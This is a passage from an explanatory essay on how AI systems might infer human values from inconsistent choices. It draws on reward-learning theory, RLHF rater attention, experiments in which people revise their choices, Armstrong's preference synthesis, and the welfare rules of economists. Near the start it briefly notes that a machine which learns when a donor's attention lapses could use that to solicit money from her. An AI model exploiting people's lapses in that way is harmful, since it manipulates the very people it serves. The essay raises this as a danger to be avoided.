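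These figures depend on how Gorman and Armstrong set up the simulation, but the danger does not. A machine that learns when the donor forgets the recipients also learns when to ask her for money for something else. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of first learning biases and then inferring values from behaviour. They accept that this too requires normative assumptions, and think listing them all by hand would be impractical.

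### Evidence from how people choose

Most of this work used simulated agents or simple models. A preprint from July 2026, by Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies similar reasoning to the ratings that developers use in RLHF. Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that most raters miss. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two options, as

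log-odds = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful rater would find, β is how much attention raters pay to it, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. A may be better by 1, with raters paying full attention (β = 1) and having no default tendency. A may instead be better by 10, with raters paying only a tenth as much attention. Or A may be worse by 1, with raters choosing it because a liking for longer answers adds 2 to the log-odds. Xing proves that ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish such explanations, because for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies fits the ratings. The default tendency plays the same role as a planner that can turn any reward into any behaviour.

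Uneven attention can also lead a reward model to rank the wrong answer first, even when most raters judge each pair correctly. Suppose answer A is really better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 in total and B wins 128, so the reward model ranks B first.

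Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes comparing 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public website. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds formed circular patterns that no set of scores could reproduce, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance (p = 0.008). The effect was small and weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce these patterns without any lapse of attention.

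Response times might supply some of the information that choices leave out. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice gave some information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. Response times gave information about the size of the gap, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with about as large a change in the odds of choosing it as a full step in the real difference, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

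The experimenters knew the right answer for every pair of bars, but nobody knows the right answer for the donor. If she decides very quickly to keep her money when alone, this suggests that giving hardly appealed to her at that moment. That is evidence against the version of the lapse account in which she gives the recipients half weight, because the decision should then have been fairly close, but not against the version in which she forgets them completely. Her response time may show how strong her inclination was, but not whether it was a mistake.

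The method looks more promising for ratings of AI answers, where a mistake is often a flaw that the rater missed. When raters split evenly, a developer could point out the differences between the answers, give them more time, and see whether the split remains. This assumes that people judge better when they pay more attention, which most raters would probably accept. But the experiments on hypocrisy suggest that people can also use extra thought to find excuses.

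A designer could also examine the process that produces a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. He bets confidently, and she calls with a strong hand. She may want his money and trust her cards. Or she may want him to win because she is attracted to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it looked at the cards or at Bob. To do the same with a person, we would have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning.

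### How people read one another

People work out what others want every day, often from very little evidence, and they frequently agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't show the problem is easier than the theorem suggests, because the theorem applies to human observers too. If people manage to infer values from behaviour, they must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

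Gorman and Armstrong describe a man who is red in the face and shouting insults. We assume that he is angry and that this is bad, and we would hardly think to write these assumptions down. Programmers can build such assumptions into a machine without noticing, for instance when they correct an "obvious" error or label data in what seems the only sensible way.

The reply gives designers some hope, since a machine could learn the assumptions from people's judgements about one another. But two observers who share an assumption will agree about the donor even if both are wrong. The assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research showing that people overlook their own biases.

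The assumptions may also be self-serving. Armstrong and Mindermann don't test this, but it would fit the finding that people judge their own selfish choices less harshly than a stranger's. The donor may apply the lapse account to herself and the audience account to a colleague who behaves exactly as she does. Nothing in their behaviour would give her a reason to change either view. A machine that learned from her account of herself would produce an idealised version of her who is generous, while one that learned from her colleague's account of her might produce a version who gives only for show.

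Requiring the machine to apply the same assumptions to everyone would remove the double standard, but it would not settle whether the donor and her colleague are both forgetful or both vain. The designer could ask the donor, but whether she cared about the recipients or about what he thought of her, she would probably say that she forgot about them.

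## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

The designer could also show the donor her two choices, giving when watched and keeping the money when alone, and ask whether she wants to change either. This is idealisation on a small scale, because she learns something about herself and reconsiders, and the designer records what she decides. Most researchers who have tried this used gambles, because the axioms (economists' term for the conditions for having a utility function) define exactly when two choices between gambles conflict.

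The statistician Leonard Savage was an early subject. In Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais gave him two choices like the ones with 100 tickets, and Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle, an axiom of his own theory. Under this principle, a form of independence, tickets that pay the same whichever option you choose should not affect your choice. Savage thought again, reversed one of his preferences, and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

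### Arguments for and against an axiom

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then had each person read an argument against their choices. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their answers, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

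In a second experiment, people read the arguments for and against Savage's axiom before choosing. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), participants found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet most followed the axiom in Allais's problem.

Slovic and Tversky's first experiment was small, and no money was at stake. A later repetition with 147 people and real payments found much more switching but the same overall result. At first, 87 people respected the principle and 60 broke it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 (53%) changed their answers to fit the principle. After reading Allais's, 33 of the 87 (38%) changed theirs to break it. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving 86 people who respected the principle.

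The direction of the violations did change. Before the arguments, people broke the principle about equally often in the direction Allais defended and in the opposite one. Afterwards, 50 people broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other. The design explains part of this shift, since nobody read an argument for the opposite pattern, though no such argument seems to exist. People apparently gave up inconsistencies they couldn't defend, and kept or even adopted one that they had an argument for.

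This makes the choice of arguments very important. If everyone had read only Savage's argument, and those who already agreed with him had not changed their minds, about 81% would have ended up respecting the principle. With only Allais's argument, about 37% would have. An AI system that helped people reflect on their values would also have to decide which arguments to show them.

### Rules that people endorse and then break

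An alternative is to ask people, before they have broken any rules, which ones they want to follow. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

1. Participants saw rules for choosing between gambles, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
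2. They made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked these choices because people often break the rules in them.
3. Whenever a participant had broken a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and her choices together. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's payment. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and on average about 85% of participants endorsed each one. But people who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows what participants did when their choices conflicted with rules they had endorsed.

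| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | If A gives at least as good a chance as B of beating any given sum, pick A | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
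| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into A and B should not change which you pick | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | If A and B have a part in common, replacing that part in both should not change which you pick | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the rule.)

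When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of such rules are mistakes by people's own standards, but they avoid claiming this of violations in general.

The 37% of conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Dominance was the most popular rule, endorsed by 90%, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a gamble that is no better in any respect. Yet people left nearly half of their conflicts with this rule unresolved. Most of them probably didn't see what was wrong, even with an explanation on the screen. Some may also have been tired, since in a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, people left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A designer therefore can't assume that a person has considered an unrevised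 choice and stands by it.

We can't treat every revision as a correction. To test whether people would follow any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, pick C over A". Only about 11% endorsed these. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had endorsed, people changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. People clearly favour sensible rules, but 20% is a high rate of compliance with rules designed to be unattractive.

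The comparison was less favourable to independence, the axiom that Allais and Savage argued about. In an online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and dropped it in 24%. For its opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to the noisier answers people give online. But people who did worse on a test of whether they check their first intuitions sided with independence most often. Those who did better were about as likely to drop the axiom as to change their choices, which we would not expect if careful thought led people towards it.

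Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirm that people want to follow the axioms, but find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that the other axioms may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. This explanation fits the results for dominance, but fits less well for consistency, which is the simplest rule. However, the original experiment produced only seven conflicts with the opposite of the consistency rule, which leaves little to compare with.

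People seem to want their preferences to be transitive, and many will fix circular preferences when they notice them. It is still unclear whether people also want their preferences to satisfy independence. If their preferences don't satisfy it, an expected utility function can't represent them.

### Whether the revisions last

A revision made in a laboratory is of little use to a designer if the person would reverse it a month later. Benjamin and colleagues had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them returned to do it again two to four weeks later. The students saw the same investments in several formats. For example, a 50% chance of a 50% chance of some income is a 25% chance of that income, so by the usual axioms it shouldn't matter whether a gamble appears in two stages or one. At first, students' answers to these two formats conflicted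 26% of the time.

The researchers then showed each person pairs of their own conflicting answers and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. They also invited people with circular preferences to rank the options. The students who came back for the second session made their answers agree in 46% of conflicts and ranked the options in 73% of cases of circular preferences. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

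One kind of conflict did not become rarer. In about 14% of cases, both at the start and at the end, people chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had already turned down another safe one. They may have cared about what they had given up, much as Allais would have expected. Benjamin and colleagues worked out that one theory of this kind predicts people will take more risks after turning down a safe option, but they found about as many people taking fewer.

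The improvement partly lasted. The median student had six conflicts at the start of the first session and two at the end. Some conflicts had returned by the second session, but there were still fewer than at the start of the first. This was true even of students who now faced different sums of money, so they must have learned something more general than a set of answers.

It is less clear that the students had discovered what they wanted. If each student had one settled ranking and all the conflicts were slips, then after she had corrected most of them, her final choices should have agreed almost as well between sessions as within a session. Among students who faced the same sums both times, final choices differed between sessions about 22% of the time, down from 27% for first choices. Within a session, conflicts had fallen to about 8%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, and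 only about a fifth of the returning students faced the same sums. Benjamin and colleagues reasonably take the improved agreement between sessions as a sign that people were moving towards the same preferences each time, but the improvement was small compared with the gain in consistency within each session.

### Mistakes, politeness and new preferences

A person who is shown that two of her choices conflict may revise one because she sees that it was a mistake, because she wants to please the experimenter, or because she had no settled preference until the question led her to form one. All three would make her answers more consistent, so the number of revisions can't show which happened.

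Several features of these experiments limit the role of politeness. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, and people changed these only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing their answers whenever somebody queried them. They may still have wanted to look consistent, which would also have led them to leave matching answers alone. The absurd rules are a better test, because a participant who only wanted to obey would have followed those too. People could also drop the rule as easily as the choice, which left them unsure which answer would please the experimenter.

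In Breig and Feldman's *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions* (2024), people saw some of their earlier choices again and could change them, but nobody pointed out any conflict. As Benjamin and colleagues describe the experiment, participants made 25 risky choices twice before revising a subset. On an index where 1 means a perfect fit with expected utility, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to 1. This may understate the effect, because people could revise only some of their choices.

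Politeness seems unlikely to explain this, because participants would have had to work out for themselves which changes made their answers more consistent. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who never sees the rule hasn't endorsed it. She may change her answer without preferring the new one on reflection.

Separating corrected mistakes from new preferences is harder. When the Cornell students explained why they had revised an answer, they said in 46% of the explanations that their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsing the axiom, the second because it suggests that thinking about the questions had helped people understand their preferences. But someone would also give the second explanation if the experiment had given her a new preference. The stockings experiment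 is a reason not to rely too heavily on either explanation.

A better test would vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the questions, and check whether people still reach the same conclusions after reflecting. If they are correcting mistakes, the order should matter less the longer they think, but if they are constructing a preference, it may continue to affect their conclusions.

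### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran a test of this kind on professional philosophers. Many people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push somebody in front of it to save the five. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of such cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people, and that it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

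The second finding matters more for idealisation. A common method in moral philosophy is to adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. A philosopher who starts with the trolley case and adjusts her principles to fit her judgements about it may end up consistent, but with different principles from those she would have reached by starting with the other case.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports a study in which some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The study also used Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue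 or were experts on it.

A short delay allows much less reflection than philosophers usually give a question, and the results are differences between groups, so many individuals may have had views that no order would change. Unlike the people with gambles, the philosophers also had no conflict to resolve. It would be difficult to show them one, because each saw the cases in only one order, and the conflict is between what she concluded and what she would have concluded in another order. The designer can tell the traveller that order affects people on average, but he can't ask her to choose between her answers and the ones she would have given in the other order, because he has no record of answers she never gave.

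### Whether she has a reason to change

So far, the designer has assumed that a person who sees a conflict ought to resolve it. The usual argument is that inconsistency leads to avoidable losses, as when the traveller paid £60 to end up with the ticket she started with. Someone who gives Allais's answers can lose money in a similar way.

Suppose someone holds a gamble in which 34 of 100 tickets pay $2,400. She prefers one in which 33 of those 34 pay $2,500, so she pays $5 to swap. The organiser then tells her whether her ticket is among the 34. If it isn't, she wins nothing under either gamble. If it is, she can have $2,400 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. She dislikes giving up a certain gain, so she pays another $5 to swap back. She ends up either $5 or $10 worse off than if she had kept her first gamble.

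A sceptic can ask why this should bother the traveller. Her preferences support describing the round trip as £60 spent on nothing, but also as three improvements, each worth the £20 she paid. Anyone who tells her to change her preferences because of the first description has to explain why she should ignore the second.

The sceptic can go further. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and £1, and also between an apple and £2. Then £1 is worth as much to her as £2, since each is worth an apple. By repeatedly swapping money for apples and back, she could gain or lose any sum without ever making a swap she minded. If we took her preferences literally, she would have no more reason to become consistent than to become less so.

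Real people don't treat £1 and £2 as equal, even if their preferences about apples are inconsistent. They hold some preferences far more firmly than others, and "the same ticket and more money is better" is about as firm as any. The traveller may have ranked the three cities while leafing through brochures, and she would give up one of those rankings long before she accepted losing £60 for nothing. This seems the best reply to the sceptic, though it changes the argument. Her reason to revise her rankings now comes from a preference she already holds more firmly, and the strength of that reason depends on how much more firmly she holds it.

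It also depends on whether there is a loss to avoid. Few people meet a travel agent who knows all their preferences, and someone who gives Allais's answers and knows her own habits can refuse the first swap. She may add that winning nothing is worse if she gave up a certain $2,400, because she would regret it. If regret is part of the outcome, her answers need not be inconsistent. The designer then has to decide whether she values avoiding regret or whether the regret is an error to correct. He can't accept every such redescription, because then no choices would ever count as inconsistent.

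Some people may be right to leave a conflict unresolved. The Cornell students declined to rank the options in 160 of the 591 circles they were shown. Their most common explanation, given in 46% of these cases, was that they didn't know which option they preferred. In only 15% did they say they found the options equally good. Someone who doesn't know whether she prefers Cardiff or Bangkok has no particular reason to pay to swap one for the other, so the threat of losing £60 gives her little reason to make up a ranking.

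## Combining conflicting preferences into one ranking

A machine that books the traveller's holiday has to choose a destination even if she won't rank Cardiff and Bangkok. Its designer could apply a rule that turns her current, conflicting preferences into a ranking. One such rule ranks every pair of options. Another, which economists developed for judging policies, leaves options unranked where her choices conflict. Some critics doubt that she has a complete ranking for any rule to find.

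### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person values, so Armstrong looked for values in the way she thinks. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes a research agenda for building a utility function in roughly these steps.

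1. Find her partial preferences. When she thinks about going to the cinema, she may picture the film with and without a friend beside her and judge one version better. The comparison changes one thing and leaves out almost everything else in the world. Armstrong defines such judgements as her preferences, which is itself a normative assumption.
2. Sort them. Some concern the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Some concern herself, such as wanting to believe only what is true. Others are meta-preferences.
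3. Merge similar judgements into broader preferences and put these on a common scale, on which the best outcome scores 1 and the average outcome 0.
4. Give each preference a weight for how strongly she feels about it.
5. Let her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. Strong ones can also change the method.
6. Combine the results into one utility function. By default, preferences about the world simply add up. For preferences about herself, Armstrong uses a formula that stops any one of them from losing too much.

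Suppose a woman can keep £20 or give it to strangers. Under each of her preferences, the better outcome scores 1 and the worse scores −1, so the average is 0. Her preference for keeping money has a weight of 5, and her preference for helping strangers has a weight of 3. Keeping the £20 therefore scores 5 − 3 = 2, and giving it away scores −2. Now suppose she also wishes she cared more about strangers, and this wish doubles the weight on helping them to 6. Keeping the money then scores 5 − 6 = −1 and giving it away scores 1, so giving it away now ranks higher.

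The result depends on the doubling, since she would have kept the money with any multiplier below 5/3. It also depends on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose he adds the option of giving £100, and each preference is proportional to the sum she gives. The average gift is now £40, and the common scale changes.

| Option | Keeping money (weight 5) | Helping strangers (weight 6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
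| Keep everything | 1 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Give £20 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| Give £100 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

She now keeps the money because of an extra option that ranks last. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no way to scale preferences with all the formal properties one would want, though several methods seemed acceptable to him.

*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the method for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes. The robot reports a slightly different weight each time someone rephrases a question, so the method uses the average. The robot also has a meta-preference for lowering each weight by its standard deviation. If the woman had the same meta-preference, it could change her ranking again. Suppose helping strangers averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and keeping money averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The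 adjusted weights are 4 and 4.5, so she keeps the £20. The adjustment guards against non-attitudes, but it also favours settled habits over values she is still working out.

The same example shows how the method handles a missing comparison. The robot dislikes every step an egg takes along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. The method fills this gap by giving the two groups the same average score, so some places on the belt score better than the floor. Armstrong admits that these values are odd, and one of the robot's meta-preferences later removes them. If the traveller had never compared a trip abroad with a week at home, the same default would still rank her favourite cities above staying at home and her least favourite below it.

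### A wish she voiced only to look good

The woman may have said that she wished to care more about strangers only because somebody was listening. If this was a plain lie, it has no effect under Armstrong's definition, which counts the option she thinks of as better. Helping strangers therefore keeps its weight of 3, and she keeps the money.

The designer has to find out whether she was lying. If the probability that she meant it is p, the expected weight of helping strangers is 3 + 3p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above two-thirds. The experiments on hypocrisy might well make him hesitate to put p that high. Armstrong hopes that neuroscience will help. If researchers think that some pattern of brain activity represents hunger, for example, they can check whether it predicts that the person will eat. A similar check on a wish to be kinder would be much harder, because the pattern should predict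 kindness only in someone with the willpower to act on the wish.

Self-deception causes more trouble. Armstrong says in the interview that people often invent a justification for what they wanted to do anyway, and that some then build it into their morality. Once the woman believes that she wants to care more about strangers, the wish is in her mental model and his definition counts it. The designer could defend this by saying she has adopted the value, whatever her reason for first voicing it. But people also adopt political views that an experimenter has falsely attributed to them, and a method that uses only her current mental model cannot exclude views she acquired that way.

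Her wish to look generous also counts as a preference. If it has a weight of 4, giving wins by 7 to 5 when somebody is watching, but otherwise keeping the money wins by 5 to 3. The method then produces a machine that helps her give in public and keep her money in private. Armstrong intends this result, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped that idealisation would make her a better person. He says that if someone is evil, the utility function should reflect that.

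### Adequate, not ideal

Armstrong generally replies to complaints about arbitrary choices that the result need only be adequate. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he says an adequate result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value of hers must strongly influence it unless her other values point firmly the other way. He compares mixing two moral theories 50–50 with mixing them 45–55. A powerful machine might produce very different worlds from the two mixtures, but someone roughly undecided between the theories should find both worlds acceptable.

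This is a good answer for the £20, since neither keeping it nor giving it away would be a disaster. It also explains why Armstrong resists tidier theories. *Synthesising divergent preferences* argues that oversimplifying might lose most of what people value, while keeping too much detail would sacrifice only a little efficiency. But the answer works only if small changes in the weights never lead from an acceptable world to a terrible one, and Armstrong accepts that such a change would mean the approach had failed. To check, the designer needs some other way of recognising a terrible outcome. Mass death is easy to recognise, but the gradual loss of something people have never put into words is harder to detect.

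*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the method has too many hand-made parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, and then larger models with more computing power did better without them. Armstrong replies in the interview that image researchers can compare a program's answers with the correct ones, but nobody has a correct utility function to compare with. More data can't show that he has simplified a person's values too much, so he has to guard against this in the design. The reply is convincing, but it means that nobody could easily detect a mistake in the design.

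The same critic doubts that people are reliable judges of how to combine their own preferences, and thinks it would be disastrous for a machine to act on much of what they say about it. A reader of Armstrong's post *A theory of human values* similarly commented that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That would prevent some bad results, but the designer, rather than the person, would then decide which meta-preferences should count.

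Another reader imagined a man called John who has no values and chooses at random between sleeping, picking flowers and killing cats. Armstrong conceded that the machine would have to project ordinary human assumptions onto John. Few people lack values altogether, but the person who gave the same greeting three very different ratings may have had no preference about greetings and picked the ratings at random.

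Armstrong says that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with. Suppose a woman has never thought about liposuction. She might oppose it if the first description she reads begins "lazy people can cheat by…", and favour it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by…". He proposes averaging over the views she might come to hold without undue influence, but leaves open which influences are undue. If she would care strongly about avoiding liposuction in half of those futures and not at all in the other half, the machine gives the preference half its full weight, which is too little in the first half and too much in the second.

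New situations can also make it unclear how her concepts apply. She likes seeing films with a friend, but she may not know whether meeting in virtual reality counts. Armstrong later worked on this problem directly. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, he compares it to the problem physicists faced when they gave up the ether and had to carry their old results over into a new framework.

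He also expects people to reject any set of values a computer assigns them, just because a computer assigned it, and says he can't capture this reaction within the method. He put the chance of solving alignment this way at 10%, though he was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

### Consistency by agreement

If the designer wants only a consistent ranking, he can impose consistency while asking the questions. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends a procedure that Jansen and colleagues published in 2022, in which a program adds whatever follows by transitivity after each answer. If the traveller says that she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the program records that she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam without asking her. The paper argues that people broadly agree on such rules, so designers can settle them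 before anyone uses the system.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants mostly endorsed transitivity and usually changed their choices to fit it. But when they changed circular choices, they decided for themselves which one to give up. In the traveller's case, the order of the questions determines which preference is dropped. The program doesn't detect that the traveller also prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff.

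| First two questions | What she answers | Ranking the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff or Bangkok; Bangkok or Amsterdam | Cardiff; Bangkok | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
| Bangkok or Amsterdam; Amsterdam or Cardiff | Bangkok; Amsterdam | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff; Cardiff or Bangkok | Amsterdam; Cardiff | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |

The designer could avoid this by asking the third question anyway and showing her the circle.

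### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that uses only a person's choices and can leave some pairs of options unranked. Option x ranks above y if and only if she never chooses y when x is available, under any condition, such as a wording or a mood. In symbols, y is not in C(X, d) for any condition d and any set of options X that contains both, where C(X, d) is what she chooses from X under d.

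Suppose the traveller ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam when she is calm, and Bangkok over Cardiff over Amsterdam when she is angry. She never chooses Amsterdam when she could have either of the others, so both rank above it. But she sometimes chooses Bangkok when Cardiff is available and sometimes the reverse, so the rule doesn't rank those two. A machine could use the rule only to avoid booking Amsterdam.

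The rule can also express the disagreement in money. Suppose she would pay up to £30 extra for Cardiff when calm, and up to £10 extra for Bangkok when angry. Then getting Cardiff instead of Bangkok is worth between −£10 and £30 to her. Averaging the two amounts would give a single figure, £10 in favour of Cardiff, but this has the same problems as averaging what she wants when hungry and when full.

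If the designer drops her angry choices, the ranking is complete, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Bernheim and Rangel allow him to drop choices when he has other evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, although they don't want to be hit. It is less clear that anger shows a misunderstanding. The traveller may be angry because an airline in Cardiff lost her luggage last year, and she may be right to hold that against the airline. The designer is therefore making a normative assumption if he drops her angry choices, and the same rule would give the opposite order if he dropped her calm ones.

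He also has to decide what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the outcome. For example, the donor gives only when somebody is watching. If being watched is only a condition, the rule doesn't rank giving against keeping. If it is part of the outcome, there are four outcomes instead of two, and the ranking preserves both of her choices, giving in public and keeping in private. The same question arises with snacks, where hunger could be a condition or part of the outcome.

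The rule has the advantage of never producing a circle, as long as the person chooses something from every set of options. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, she couldn't choose any of the three when offered all of them. Suppose the traveller with circular preferences picks Cardiff when all three cities are available. She never chooses Bangkok when she could have Cardiff, or Amsterdam when she could have Bangkok, so the rule places Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. But it leaves Cardiff and Amsterdam unranked, because she picks Cardiff from all three and Amsterdam when only those two are on offer. The ranking therefore isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it exactly.

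Sensitivity to noise is a serious weakness of this rule. Because the rule depends on what a person never chooses, one mistake is enough to remove a ranking. If the traveller always prefers Cardiff but picks Bangkok by mistake 1% of the time, a designer who watches 100 choices has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake. More data therefore makes the ranking less complete, the opposite of its effect with averaging. Hardly anyone in the kidney study was perfectly consistent, so applying the rule strictly would leave gaps in nearly everyone's ranking. The designer could ignore the traveller's very rare choices, but he would have to choose the cut-off.

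### People who choose the same way regardless

In 2020, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck proposed a way to fill some of these gaps, using people whose choices don't depend on the framing. They illustrated it with pension plans, which far more employees join when the employer enrols them automatically.

Suppose that 90% of employees are in the plan when they have to opt out of it, and 50% when they have to opt in. If nobody reacts against the default, 50% join either way, 10% stay out either way, and 40% go along with whichever default the employer sets. Among the 60% who choose consistently, 83% (50 out of 60) prefer to be in the plan. The choices of the other 40% don't show what they prefer, so the share of all employees who prefer to be in the plan could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

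To narrow that range, a researcher has to know how people who follow the default differ from people who don't. If those who follow it are younger or poorer, for example, the researcher can compare them with consistent choosers of the same age and income. This works only if people who are alike in those respects have similar preferences. It might fail if the people who resist the default are mostly those with the most to gain from the plan.

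The method also can't identify the traveller's own preference if she picks Cardiff when calm and Bangkok when angry, because she is then one of the people whose choices don't show what they prefer. The designer can find out what similar people choose in both moods and might reasonably use that as a first guess, but he would be using their preferences in place of hers.

### Whether a rational self lies underneath

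Calling her angry choice a mistake suggests that she has a correct preference and that anger kept her from acting on it. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that much of behavioural economics makes the same assumption. They said economists treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to remove the distortions.

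They object that psychology has found no such agent, and that perfect reasoning would not supply the missing preferences. Suppose someone takes cake when the cafeteria displays the cake first, and fruit when it displays the fruit first. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, she may still feel more like having cake when she sees it first, and neither choice involves an error of logic. To say which she "really" prefers, an economist has to explain how correct reasoning would lead to one answer, and Infante and colleagues think nobody has done so.

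The best reply is that we can recognise some mistakes without assuming an inner agent. The traveller who books Bangkok because she wrongly thinks the rains are over wants dry weather, and would say so today. People who changed their circular choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment were applying a rule they had already endorsed. In both cases, the person already accepts the standard used to correct them. But this covers only part of what designers would like to correct. It doesn't settle the cake example, or whether the traveller's true ranking of Cardiff and Bangkok is the one she gives when calm or the one she gives when angry. On those questions the critics seem to be right. A designer who completes the ranking has made something new, as Armstrong openly says he does.

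Sugden has proposed giving people more opportunities, whatever they do with them. A machine that followed this proposal would hold both bookings for as long as it could and let the traveller choose on the day. This is often sensible, but it helps little when the machine has to act without her, or when a smoker asks it to keep cigarettes out of the house.

### Values before preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a complete ranking underlies people's preferences, but they want machines to work with the values from which people construct those preferences. In their model, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as comfort or honesty. She then weighs those judgements against each other as far as she can, and decides. Where she can't weigh them, her ranking stays incomplete. Their example is a choice between remaining in a democracy at severe risk of poverty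 and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

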